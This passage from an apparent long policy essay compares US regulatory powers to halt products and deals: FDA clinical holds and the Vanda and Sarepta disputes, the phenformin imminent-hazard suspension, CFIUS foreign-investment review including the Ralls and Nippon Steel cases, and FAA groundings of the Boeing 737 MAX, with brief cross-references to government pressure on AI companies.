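Secrecy further limits the evidence, because the FDA generally will not confirm that an application exists unless the sponsor has already disclosed it. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* notes that most of what outsiders know about particular holds comes from the companies. A private company may not disclose a hold at all. A listed company usually has to tell investors about a hold that matters to its value, but it can choose what to emphasize in the announcement.

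Secrecy about clinical holds keeps other developers from learning that a similar product has injured someone. The usual defense is that applications contain trade secrets and that sponsors would be less candid if rivals could read them. The FDA became more open about a later stage, publishing the letters in which it declines to approve finished drugs. It paused publication in April 2026 after an unnamed company complained that the agency had not removed all the confidential information, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026).

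### Vanda's challenge in court

Few sponsors sue over a hold. Vanda Pharmaceuticals, a US company, has done so repeatedly over a drug called tradipitant.

In 2016 Vanda applied to test tradipitant for gastroparesis, a chronic but nonfatal stomach disorder that causes nausea and vomiting. It had given the drug to rats for six months and to dogs for three, and the FDA allowed a four-week human trial. In April 2018 Vanda proposed keeping patients on the drug for another 12 months. FDA officials said they first needed a nine-month study in a non-rodent animal, though they accepted an eight-week extension in the meantime. Vanda refused to run the study because the researchers would have to kill the animals. On December 19, 2018, after an internal FDA council agreed with the reviewers, the agency imposed a partial hold on any human trial longer than three months.

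Vanda sued in February 2019, arguing that the FDA had given no adequate scientific basis for the hold and had treated an international guidance document as binding law. In *Tradipitant Vanda Complaint* (2019), the company also argued that officials had never found tradipitant to pose an unreasonable risk. This last point was weak because the statute also allows holds for other reasons that the FDA sets by regulation, including insufficient information.

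The complaint about the guidance was stronger. The FDA had said in its hold letter that the guidance "required" nine-month studies, and it soon asked the judge to send the case back so that it could explain itself better. *A Doggone Shame for Vanda* (Koblitz, 2019) reports that Vanda wanted the judge to cancel the hold in the meantime. The judge left it in place. The FDA then reached the same decision but explained it at much greater length. It said that the earlier animal studies had shown signs of toxicity and that officials wanted to know whether these grew worse over time.

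Judge John Bates ruled for the FDA on January 31, 2020. His opinion, published by FindLaw as *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc., et al. v. Food and Drug Administration, et al*, made three points that matter for holds in general. The FDA may impose a hold at any time without first hearing the sponsor's case. After a sponsor sues, the responsible officials may expand on the FDA's original reasons but may not add new ones. Finally, Vanda could have sent its new evidence to the FDA and received a decision within 30 days, but it had not done so.

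Bates also rejected Vanda's argument that the FDA had not shown that results in dogs predict effects in people, because the law treats animal results as relevant (Mezher, 2020, *Court Sides With FDA in Vanda Clinical Hold Suit*). Bates considered the guidance only a policy statement and concluded that the hold rested on the regulation.

Koblitz (2020), in *Paw Shucks*, a lawyer's commentary on the ruling, wrote that it is almost impossible to overcome a court's deference to the FDA's scientific expertise without clear error or malfeasance. She had predicted at the start that the FDA would get the case back, explain itself and win. That seems to be what happened, although the lawsuit did get Vanda a detailed scientific explanation that it should have received with the original order.

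Vanda did not appeal, and the hold later caused it further trouble. In 2021 it asked for "fast track" status, which brings more FDA advice and a quicker review. FDA staff use a checklist under which a drug cannot qualify if the supporting data come from a trial on hold. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FDA's refusal. Senior Judge Edwards (2024) explained in *An opinion was released in case 23-5200, Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. FDA* that Vanda had asked for approval to treat a chronic illness and, without long-term trials, could not show that the drug might meet that need. The FDA had suggested seeking approval for short-term relief instead, but Vanda declined.

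Edwards applied the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which requires judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves instead of deferring to the agency's. That may help a sponsor that argues the FDA lacks the power to impose a particular hold. It helps much less if the sponsor disputes the FDA's interpretation of a toxicity study, because Congress left that judgment to the agency.

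Vanda had more success with a review inside the FDA. Another partial hold had limited participants in a motion-sickness trial to 90 doses of tradipitant. In October 2025 the company agreed to drop its lawsuit over that hold as part of a wider settlement (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025). Senior officials at the FDA's drug center then reviewed the hold again. They accepted that people would not take the drug continuously, because motion sickness is occasional and short-lived, and that a further six-month dog study was therefore unnecessary (American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness*). The FDA lifted the hold in early December and approved the drug for motion sickness, under the name Nereus, later that month.

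The internal appeal took about two months, while the first lawsuit had taken a year and failed. But the two routes were not wholly separate, because Vanda had several cases pending against the FDA by then and the agency had its own reasons to settle. In August 2025 the appeals court had ruled that the FDA wrongly denied Vanda a hearing before rejecting an application to market a different drug for jet lag (Bloomberg Law's *Vanda’s Jet Lag Drug Gets Fresh FDA Look After Court Ruling* (2025)). The FDA must by law offer an applicant the opportunity for a hearing before it finally refuses to approve a drug, but not before it imposes a hold.

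The FDA again refused to approve tradipitant for gastroparesis in March 2026. In April, Vanda sued over a partial hold that prevents long-term study of the drug in patients with the condition. The company claims that neither of the FDA's two stated reasons makes sense, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vanda Sues FDA Over Suspended Drug Study for Stomach Disorder* (2026).

### Sarepta and the request to stop shipments

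A clinical hold applies to trials. Once a drug is on the market, the FDA often begins by asking the company to stop selling it, and the company can refuse.

Sarepta sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The disease destroys boys' muscles, usually leaves them unable to walk by their early teens, and shortens their lives. In March and June 2025 the company disclosed that two teenage patients had died of liver failure after treatment. Both had already lost the ability to walk. In June Sarepta stopped shipments for patients who could not walk but continued to supply boys who still could.

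In July a third death became public. A 51-year-old man had died of liver failure in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy, for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy. That product used the same type of modified virus as Elevidys to carry genes into the body. On July 18 the FDA put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on hold and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, saying its own analysis had found no new safety problem in patients who could walk.

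Three days later, Sarepta gave in and announced a temporary pause starting at the end of July 22. It said it wanted to keep a productive relationship with the FDA and complete new safety warnings. The law had not changed, but Sarepta needed the agency to agree to those warnings, lift the trial holds and review its future products. The company faced some of the same pressure that led OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, but the FDA made its request in public, where Sarepta could answer it.

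On July 28, after a six-day pause, the FDA recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk. By then it had also investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys and concluded that the treatment was not the cause. In November 2025 the agency limited the approved use to patients who can walk and required its most serious type of warning. Citeline's *Cell & Gene Therapies* notes that a study in patients who cannot walk is to follow.

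Sarepta's distinction between the two groups therefore held up, but the FDA's request was not unreasonable. On July 18 officials knew of three deaths from liver failure linked to the same type of virus, and did not know whether boys who could walk faced a smaller version of the same risk. Patients also receive the treatment only once, and nobody can remove it from the body afterward. A boy close to losing the ability to walk might lose his chance of treatment during a long pause, but a six-day pause does such patients little harm, which is the best argument for the request.

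### The imminent-hazard power and phenformin

If Sarepta had kept refusing, the FDA would have needed to use a formal power. To withdraw approval of most drugs, the FDA ordinarily uses section 505(e) of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, which requires "due notice and opportunity for hearing" (Social Security Administration, *P.L. 75–717*, 1938). This process can be slow. The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in October 2020, but the company's objections kept it on the market until April 2023.

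Section 505(e) also contains an emergency exception. If the secretary of health and human services finds an "imminent hazard to the public health", the secretary may suspend a drug's approval immediately and offer an expedited hearing afterwards. The secretary cannot delegate this decision to the FDA. Elevidys is a biological product with a different kind of license, so the FDA would have used a separate rule that lets it suspend such a license when there is a danger to health.

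| Question | Clinical hold | Imminent-hazard suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order it? | The director of an FDA review division | Only the health secretary |
| On what finding? | Unreasonable risk to participants, or another listed ground such as missing information | An imminent hazard to the public health |
| With what notice and reasons? | Discussion first unless the risk is immediate; written reasons within 30 days | Prompt notice after the suspension |
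| For how long? | No maximum | Until the withdrawal proceedings end, unless lifted sooner |
| On what lifting conditions? | Correcting the stated deficiencies or otherwise satisfying the FDA | None set in advance; the company can contest the finding |
| Under whose review? | FDA managers, then a court | An expedited hearing, then a court |

The only well-known use of the imminent-hazard power concerned phenformin, a diabetes pill. It could cause lactic acidosis, a buildup of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. In October 1976, FDA advisers recommended taking the drug off the market, and the agency began ordinary withdrawal proceedings in May 1977. Public Citizen's Health Research Group, a consumer organization, had meanwhile petitioned for faster action. On July 25, Joseph Califano, then the secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, declared phenformin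 an imminent hazard.

Califano's emergency order gave doctors 90 days to move patients from phenformin to other treatments. More than 300,000 Americans were taking the drug. Its danger came from continued use over months, while an immediate ban could have made diabetics seriously ill if they stopped abruptly without a substitute.

A group of doctors and patients asked a federal court in Washington to block the emergency order against phenformin, but the court refused in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977). It accepted that a hazard can be imminent without being a sudden crisis, if serious harm is likely before ordinary proceedings would end. The ordinary proceedings on phenformin ended in November 1978, about 13 months after the emergency order took the drug off general sale.

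The power is rarely used, for at least two reasons. Companies usually withdraw a drug once the FDA makes clear that it considers the drug dangerous, partly because they fear lawsuits from injured patients. A cabinet secretary must also make the decision personally, which discourages casual use. A division director can hold a trial over missing data because few people yet depend on the drug. Suspending a marketed drug disrupts the treatment of people who already depend on it, and the law requires a stronger finding from a more accountable official.

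### Whether the FDA is too cautious

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency had approved and none on its failure to approve one. His complaint is still central to the argument that the FDA is too cautious. Patients injured by a drug are far more visible than those who die waiting for one, so officials who want to avoid blame have reason to ask for another study.

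The FDA has come under more pressure to approve drugs since Schmidt's day. AIDS activists protested outside its headquarters in 1988 because it was approving drugs too slowly. Since 1992, companies have paid fees to fund reviews, and in return the FDA sets target dates for completing them. Patients with rare diseases have also become effective lobbyists, and they influenced the approval of Elevidys. Peter Marks, then head of the biologics center, overruled his own reviewers to approve the drug in 2023 and again to widen its use in 2024. The two teenagers who died were in the group added in 2024.

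The FDA also faced a political backlash for its caution in July 2025. Patients' families and conservative commentators attacked the request to stop shipments, and Vinay Prasad, who had succeeded Marks, left the agency the day after it recommended that shipments resume. He returned within two weeks. Officials can suffer for delaying a treatment, at least when patients are organized and the treatment is already on sale. A hold on a first trial attracts much less protest, because nobody has yet taken the drug and the public may not know about it. Schmidt's argument probably still applies best to that stage.

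Early trials call for caution because participants take the risk before anyone knows whether they will benefit. In 1993 doctors at the National Institutes of Health gave an experimental hepatitis drug, fialuridine, to 15 patients. After several weeks, seven developed liver failure, and five of them died. The damage appeared late, which supports the FDA's wish for long safety studies in cases such as Vanda's. The trial also supports Vanda's doubts about how much such studies reveal, because earlier animal tests had not predicted the damage.

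Holds do not appear to be the main cause of delay. More than nine in ten initial applications to the drug center in 2013 passed the 30-day review without one. *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan by the FDA's parent department, HHS, to speed up early trials, describes the 30-day wait as comparable to those in China and Australia and attributes most of the delay to other steps. Sponsors take an average of 380 days between asking for a first meeting with the FDA and filing an application, and ethics reviews and contract negotiations can add up to 13 months after that.

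The hold power may still cause part of the earlier delay. The department admits that the FDA "has not clearly communicated its requirements" for first trials in humans, so companies guess, and many run unnecessary studies because a hold would hurt them more than the extra work. The department estimates that clearer requirements could save sponsors 6 to 12 months, but this figure is the FDA's belief, and the department is using it to argue for a policy it has already chosen. If the estimate is even roughly right, companies lose more time preparing to avoid a hold than the 30-day review takes, and the FDA could save them much of that time by publishing what it expects, while keeping its power to stop a trial.

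## National-security review of foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and can suspend a deal during its review, but only the president can prohibit one. An FDA reviewer who doubts a drug can ask for another animal study, whereas CFIUS has to predict what a foreign owner might do, partly from secret intelligence. Congress set a time limit for the whole CFIUS process, which clinical holds lack. It also made the criteria much vaguer than those for clinical holds and barred courts from reviewing the president's conclusion. Under the same criteria, President Joe Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in January 2025 and President Donald Trump approved it in June.

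### Which deals the committee reviews

President Gerald Ford set up CFIUS in 1975, but for the next 13 years the government had no clear legal power to block a deal. In 1987 the Japanese company Fujitsu gave up a plan to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, a US chipmaker, after fierce opposition from officials and the industry. Abdelhady writes in *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment* that opponents still complained that the government had no legal means of stopping such a sale. Fujitsu had yielded to informal pressure, much as OpenAI did over GPT-5.6, and Congress responded in 1988 by creating a formal power to block deals in section 721 of the Defense Production Act.

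The Treasury secretary chairs the committee. Its other voting members include the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. Under section 721, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, they can review:

- a purchase that could give a foreign person control of a US business, meaning the power to decide important matters, with or without a majority of the shares;
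- a smaller investment in a business that handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, private technical information or a say in certain decisions;
- a purchase or lease of land at a port or near a military base or other sensitive site;
- a change in an existing investor's rights that has one of the first two effects, or an arrangement designed to evade review.

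The definition of critical technology largely follows export-control law. It includes emerging technologies controlled under section 4817, one of the provisions that Lutnick used against Anthropic.

Most filing is voluntary, but companies must file for some investments in critical technology and for deals that would give a foreign government a substantial interest in one of the sensitive businesses above. They can submit either a full notice or a declaration, which is a summary of about five pages.

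Companies file voluntarily because clearance gives them what lawyers call a safe harbor. Once the committee has cleared a deal, neither it nor the president can reopen the case unless a party gave false or incomplete information or seriously breached the conditions. An unfiled deal has no such protection, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes that the committee's power to review it never expires. In July 2025, for example, Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, a US maker of video-display equipment that it had bought in 2020.

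CFIUS also looks for deals that the parties have not filed with it. In its annual report for 2025, it said it had found thousands of possible cases, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing in nine.

### The timetable

The law sets a limit for each stage:

1. The committee has 30 days to respond to a declaration. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start its own review, or tell the companies that it cannot decide on the information given.
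2. After accepting a full notice, it has 45 days for a review.
3. If concerns remain, it has another 45 days for an investigation. Deals that involve control by a foreign government, or certain risks to critical infrastructure, normally go to this stage.
4. In extraordinary circumstances the chair can extend the investigation once, by 15 days.
5. If the committee refers the deal to the president, he has 15 days to announce a decision.

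A full notice should take no more than 120 days from acceptance to the president's decision. In 2025 the committee extended only eight investigations, and cases that closed during the investigation stage took a median of 91 days. It cleared 67 percent of all deals in the first stage, which is either a 30-day assessment or a 45-day review.

In practice companies can wait much longer. If they have not agreed on conditions by the deadline, they often withdraw the notice and refile it, which restarts the clock. They did so with 51 of the notices filed in 2025. Refiling is formally the companies' choice, but the alternative may be that CFIUS refers the deal to the president and recommends blocking it. The deadlines also stop when Congress fails to fund the government. Such lapses suspended the deadlines in active cases for more than 120 days in total, and CFIUS left those days out of its figures.

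During its review, the committee can suspend a pending deal. If the deal has already closed, the committee can impose interim conditions, such as barring the new owner from a site. These powers let officials act against an urgent risk before the president decides.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Before suspending a deal, imposing conditions or referring the deal to the president, the committee must analyze the risk in three parts. CFIUS defines them in its published risk framework:

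- threat is a function of the foreign person's intent and capability to harm national security;
- vulnerability is how far the nature of the US business exposes national security to harm;
- consequence is the harm that could reasonably follow if the foreign person exploited the vulnerability.

Suppose a company with close ties to a hostile government wants to buy an American laboratory that stores soldiers' genetic data. The threat comes from the buyer's ties and its ability to pass on the data. The vulnerability is the laboratory's records, and the possible consequence is that foreign spies identify or blackmail soldiers. A buyer from a friendly country would pose less threat, and a chain of bakeries would have little for a hostile buyer to exploit.

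The Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat, normally within 30 days. Congress gave the director no vote and no policy role on the committee, which makes it harder for officials who want a particular result to shape the intelligence.

The legal standard is still low. To prohibit a deal, the president must find credible evidence that the buyer "might take action that threatens to impair the national security", and must conclude that other laws are inadequate to deal with the threat. The buyer need not have done anything wrong. The law lists ten factors to consider, from defense production to energy supply, and allows any other factor that the president or the committee thinks appropriate. Biden's 2022 executive order directed more attention to supply chains, cybersecurity and personal data.

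CFIUS has also published a matrix of eight common kinds of risk, with examples of conditions that might address each. The matrix helps companies prepare, but the committee reserves "sole discretion" to demand different terms or to recommend a prohibition.

### Mitigation agreements

A mitigation agreement is a set of binding conditions that companies accept so that a deal can go ahead. The committee can also impose conditions without the companies' agreement. Either way, it must decide that the conditions resolve the security concern, considering whether they are likely to work and whether officials can verify compliance. Conditions in 2025 included keeping certain data and equipment in the United States, separating computer networks, limiting what the foreign investor could see, and guaranteeing supplies to the government.

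Most of the work on these agreements comes after they are signed, when one or more agencies monitor each one under a written compliance plan. The agencies can require regular reports and outside audits, inspect the site, or place a government-approved security officer in the company. A breach can lead to a fine, an order to fix the problem or, if no other remedy is adequate, a new review of the whole deal. In 2024 the committee announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for failing to prevent and promptly report unauthorized access to sensitive data, in breach of conditions it had accepted as part of its merger with Sprint.

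At the end of 2025, officials were monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. They had ended 23 and substantially changed four during the year. The law requires periodic reviews so that companies do not have to follow terms that no longer serve a purpose.

CFIUS's monitoring appears to have weakened in 2025. *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*, an article from the law firm Wiley Rein, lists 79 site visits and five civil penalties in 2024. For 2025, CFIUS reported 40 visits and mentioned no penalties for breaches of agreements. The government shutdown and staff shortages probably explain some of the fall. Companies may also have complied better, but that is harder to know with fewer inspections.

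### What the figures show

| Outcome for deals filed in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Declarations | 140 |
| Full notices | 207 |
| Notices that went to investigation | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 61 |
| Withdrawn notices that companies filed again | 51 |
| Notices cleared with a mitigation agreement | 15 |
| Presidential prohibitions | 2 |

Presidents prohibit very few deals. Over the ten years to 2025, companies filed 2,263 notices, and presidents made nine decisions. But many companies abandon their deals before a case reaches the president. In 2025, seven deals ended because the committee found no conditions that would work or the companies rejected the ones it proposed. Presidential prohibitions stopped two more. Companies filed 207 notices that year, including 37 repeat filings, so the process stopped nine of about 170 separate deals, or roughly 5 percent. This figure excludes investors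 who never made an offer because they expected a refusal, and nobody can count them.

Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) notes that mitigation stayed at 12 percent of notices for a second year while abandonments rose. That 12 percent covers 25 notices, compared with the 15 cleared deals in the table, including some where officials imposed conditions only until the companies had abandoned the deal. So few deals are stopped each year that a small increase may reflect the particular buyers more than a tougher committee.

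### The Oregon wind farms

The leading court case on the committee's procedure concerns a small company called Ralls. Its two owners were Chinese citizens and senior managers at the Sany Group, a Chinese manufacturer of wind turbines. In March 2012, without first notifying CFIUS, Ralls bought four American companies that held the rights to build wind farms in Oregon.

The sites were near a US Navy training base. According to *CFIUS* (Martin, 2015), the Navy objected to the location of one site, and Ralls agreed to move that project. Ralls also pointed out that foreign-made turbines already stood in the area. It filed a notice in June 2012, after the purchase.

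The committee concluded that the purchase threatened national security. In July it ordered Ralls to stop construction and stay away from the sites, and in August it restricted any sale of the projects. On September 28 President Barack Obama prohibited the deal, the first time in 22 years that a president had used the power. He gave Ralls 14 days to clear the sites and 90 days to sell, as *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls* reports.

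Ralls had answered the committee's questions and made presentations. But neither the committee nor Obama had told the company what evidence they relied on, according to Akin Gump's *Court Orders CFIUS to Increase Transparency but Rejects Review of Presidential Determination*. Ralls could argue that wind farms were harmless, but it did not know whether officials were worried about its owners, the turbines, the view of the base, or something else.

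Ralls sued, and Judge Amy Berman Jackson dismissed the case in 2013, reasoning that the company had received notice and submitted its views before the decision. The extra process it wanted was limited, and she found that the factors "weigh overwhelmingly in favor of the government", as quoted in Hunton's *DC Circuit Finds Buyers in Transactions Under Exon-Florio Review Are Entitled to*.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed her decision in July 2014 (*Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S*). Section 721 exempts the president's actions and findings from judicial review, so the court could not ask whether the wind farms were dangerous or whether Obama should have chosen a milder remedy. But it found no clear sign in the law or its history that Congress had also meant to bar constitutional challenges to the procedure, so it could decide whether Ralls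 had received due process.

The government argued that Ralls had no protected property because Ralls knew the president might undo the purchase and had chosen not to seek clearance. The court disagreed, reasoning that Ralls fully owned the companies under state law and that the federal government could not remove constitutional protection simply by warning that it might take property later.

The court then set out what the government owed Ralls before the president acted, which Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) summarizes in three parts:

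- notice of the action that the government intended to take;
- access to the unclassified evidence behind it;
- an opportunity to rebut that evidence.

Ralls' talks with the committee were not enough, because the company could not answer concerns that nobody had described to it. The government could still keep classified evidence secret. The court revived Ralls' challenge to the committee's interim orders, even though Obama's order had replaced them, because interim orders end before a court can review them and Ralls could face another one.

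### What the ruling changed

On November 21, 2014, the committee gave Ralls 3,487 pages of unclassified documents, according to Mayer Brown's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review of Chinese Investment* (2014). The court had not canceled Obama's order, and Ralls still did not have its wind farms.

Ralls and the government settled in autumn 2015. Ralls still had to sell, but it could choose the buyer. fDi Intelligence, citing Chinese state television, identified the buyer as an Atlanta doctor of Chinese origin. Neither side published the terms. Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* suggests that each wanted to keep what it had won rather than risk more litigation. The committee had approved Ralls' purchases of wind farms in Colorado and Texas, which supports the view that officials objected to the Oregon location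 and not simply to Chinese owners.

Because of the ruling, officials now commonly send companies a letter setting out their unclassified concerns before referring a deal to the president. A company that knows the concerns can offer conditions to address them, so the ruling may have saved some deals. Such cases cannot be counted because the process is confidential.

There is little sign that the 2014 Ralls ruling made presidents more reluctant to prohibit deals. They prohibited only two between 1988 and the ruling, and all nine presidential decisions in the committee's ten-year count came afterwards. More sensitive technology and worse relations with China probably explain the increase. No court has struck down a prohibition for lack of evidence, because the law still bars judges from considering whether the evidence was sufficient. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS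 May Provide a Peek* predicted that the ruling might change the process "if not the outcome", and this seems to have been right.

The protection may also be narrower than it appears. JD Supra's *DC Circuit Court's Surprising Ruling* notes that most companies file before they complete a purchase, whereas Ralls already owned the wind farms. A buyer with only a contract may have a weaker claim to protected property. If courts accept that distinction, a company that waits for clearance would have fewer rights than one that completes its purchase without seeking it.

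With the ruling included, the answers to the six questions are as follows.

| Question | Committee's suspension or conditions | President's prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order the hold? | The committee, or its lead agency for conditions | Only the president |
| On what finding? | A national-security risk, based on the three-part analysis | Credible evidence that the buyer might harm national security, and no other adequate law |
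| With what notice and reasons? | Discussions with officials; due process may require more | Notice, unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, at least for a buyer that already owns the business |
| For how long? | A suspension lasts only while the case is under review; conditions can last for years | As long as the president considers appropriate |
| On what lifting conditions? | Clearance, or terms that resolve the risk | None required |
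| Under whose review? | The federal appeals court in Washington | The same court, but only on questions such as due process |

### Nippon Steel and the politics of a broad standard

Critics complain that such loose criteria let politicians demand things that have little to do with security. Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel is a good test of this complaint because Japan is a close ally and the companies' plans were public.

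Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed in December 2023 to buy Pittsburgh-based US Steel for about $15 billion. The United Steelworkers union opposed the deal. Pennsylvania was closely contested in the 2024 presidential election, and both Trump and Biden publicly opposed the sale long before CFIUS finished its review. The union endorsed Biden six days after he said US Steel should remain American-owned.

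The committee told the companies in an August 2024 letter that Nippon might cut steel production in the United States, leaving too little for transport, energy and other essential industries. This concern fits the law, whose first listed factor is domestic production needed for national defense. It fits the definition of threat less easily, since a company that closes an unprofitable mill does not intend to harm the country. But CFIUS also counts actions in its risk matrix that "could result in" reduced supply to the government or other sensitive buyers, and that wording covers ordinary business decisions by a friendly owner.

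Nippon offered to invest $2.7 billion in older mills and, late in the review, to give the government a veto over cuts in production capacity for ten years. The companies said officials never seriously negotiated over their proposals. In December 2024 the committee told Biden that its members could not agree, and on January 3, 2025, he prohibited the deal. The companies sued, arguing that he had decided for political reasons and that the review had been a sham. Their claim went beyond the one in *Ralls*, because they had received a letter describing the concerns and had answered it at length. They argued that a right to respond is worth nothing if the president has already made up his mind.

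No court ruled on that argument. In April Trump ordered a new review, and on June 13 he allowed the purchase on the condition that the companies sign a mitigation agreement. The deal closed five days later. CFIUS recorded one agreement in 2025 that followed a new review of a deal a president had already prohibited, but it did not name the companies.

Under the final terms, Nippon promised to invest about $11 billion in US Steel by 2028. The government received a "golden share", which carries veto rights but no stake in the profits. The company needs the president's consent to cut the promised investment, move production or jobs abroad, close certain plants, change its name or leave Pittsburgh. US Steel's charter gives these powers to Trump or his representative while he is president, and afterwards to the Treasury and Commerce departments. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop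 processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration threatened to use its veto, *The Wall Street Journal* reported.

The case gives the critics a good deal of support. The buyer, the target and the price were the same in January and June. Some of the new terms, such as the veto over production cuts, address the risk the committee had identified. Others, such as those on the company's name and the city of its head office, have a much less obvious connection to national security. Trump could obtain those promises because Nippon had no other way to complete a purchase it had pursued for 18 months, and no court could review whether each condition matched a risk.

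A defender of the outcome could reply that the terms had changed as well as the president. Nippon had offered the government a veto over capacity cuts before Biden's decision, but the final agreement quadrupled the promised investment and gave the government a permanent share with wider powers. If Biden's concern was that a ten-year promise could expire or prove hard to enforce, the stronger agreement was a reason to decide differently. Biden did not explain publicly why the earlier offer was inadequate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change reflected better protection. One can conclude only that the law allowed political bargaining and gave outsiders no way to distinguish it from a real judgment about risk.

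### The defense of discretion and secrecy

Leaving the committee some discretion makes sense. If the law listed which buyers and businesses were dangerous, a hostile government could design a purchase that fell just outside the list. Threats also change faster than laws. Few lawmakers in 1988 would have thought of a dating app as a security risk, but in 2019 the committee pressed Grindr's Chinese owner to sell it because of the personal data the app held.

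Secrecy protects both intelligence and the companies. Telling a buyer why officials distrust it could reveal a source. Section 721 forbids officials to publish what the parties file, with limited exceptions, which encourages businesses to file voluntarily and disclose trade secrets. A buyer can often withdraw without the public learning that officials considered it a threat. But the president must announce a decision, and members of Congress can request briefings on completed cases.

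These arguments justify secret evidence better than they justify unexplained decisions. After *Ralls*, the committee had to give a buyer the unclassified evidence against it. Presidents still issued nine decisions in the following decade, which suggests that the requirement did not cripple the government. Officials could likewise link each condition in an agreement to one of the eight published kinds of risk without revealing any intelligence. The president could still judge how serious the risk was, but it would be harder to present a promise about the company's name or head office as a security measure.

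## Grounding aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft type that airlines and passengers already depend on, and sometimes does so within hours. In March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people, and kept it grounded for 20 months. In January 2024 it grounded some 737-9s, a version of the MAX, after a panel blew out in flight, and approved their return in less than three weeks. Both times the FAA eventually published exactly what airlines had to do to each aircraft before it could carry passengers again.

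### Three ways to stop an aircraft

The broadest power is in section 46105(c) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Regulations and orders*. If the FAA's administrator "is of the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety, the administrator can issue an order immediately, without notice and without following the Administrative Procedure Act. The FAA must then immediately begin a proceeding to deal with the emergency.

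The agency more often issues an airworthiness directive, a rule that owners of a particular aircraft model must follow. Most directives require an inspection or a new part by a deadline, and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. An emergency directive binds owners as soon as they receive it and can forbid further flight.

Section 44709 also allows the FAA to suspend a certificate, such as a pilot's license or the type certificate that approves an aircraft's design. The FAA suspended the McDonnell Douglas DC-10's type certificate in 1979, after a crash in Chicago killed 273 people.

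| Question | Emergency order | Emergency directive | Emergency suspension of a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order it? | The FAA administrator | FAA safety officials, by delegation | The FAA administrator |
| On what finding? | An emergency that requires immediate action | An unsafe condition likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design | Safety and the public interest require it, and it cannot wait |
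| With what notice and reasons? | No notice required | Written reasons; public comment afterwards | Reasons, but no chance to answer first |
| For how long? | No maximum | Until the owner completes the required work | No general maximum |
| On what lifting conditions? | None required in advance | The work listed in the directive | None required in advance |
| Under whose review? | A federal appeals court | A federal appeals court | The National Transportation Safety Board, then a court |

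The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that investigates accidents and hears appeals over certificates. Under the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020), a certificate holder has 48 hours after receiving an emergency order to ask the board whether an emergency exists. The board must answer within five days of the request, and if it finds no emergency, the order has no effect during the appeal. It must decide the appeal within 60 days of filing and does not have to accept the FAA's version of the facts.

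Congress added the five-day check in 2000. Pilots' unions and airline groups supported it as a way to provide due process "where now none exists", according to AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"*. But the check covers only orders against certificates. In 2019 the FAA prohibited airlines from operating the MAX but left Boeing's type certificate in place, and in 2024 it grounded aircraft with a directive. These were the two most prominent groundings of recent years, and nobody could take either to the NTSB for the fastest review in aviation law.

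### The crashes and the first groundings

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

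The FAA responded in November with a directive that added emergency instructions to the flight manual. Airlines kept flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on new software, and the FAA relied on pilots to recognize and correct the fault. In December an internal FAA analysis, which a House committee made public a year later, estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it was not fixed. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

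China grounded the model the next day, pointing out that two newly delivered aircraft had crashed soon after takeoff. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed on March 12. In *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019), it acknowledged that investigators were still looking for the exact causes, but it could not rule out a similar cause for both crashes. Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting administrator, said the same day that his agency's review gave no basis for a grounding.

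Canada's transport minister grounded the MAX on March 13, citing satellite data that showed similar flight paths. Business Jet Traveler reported that Boeing recommended a grounding the same day "out of an abundance of caution". Elwell then issued the US order. Dozens of countries had acted before him, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

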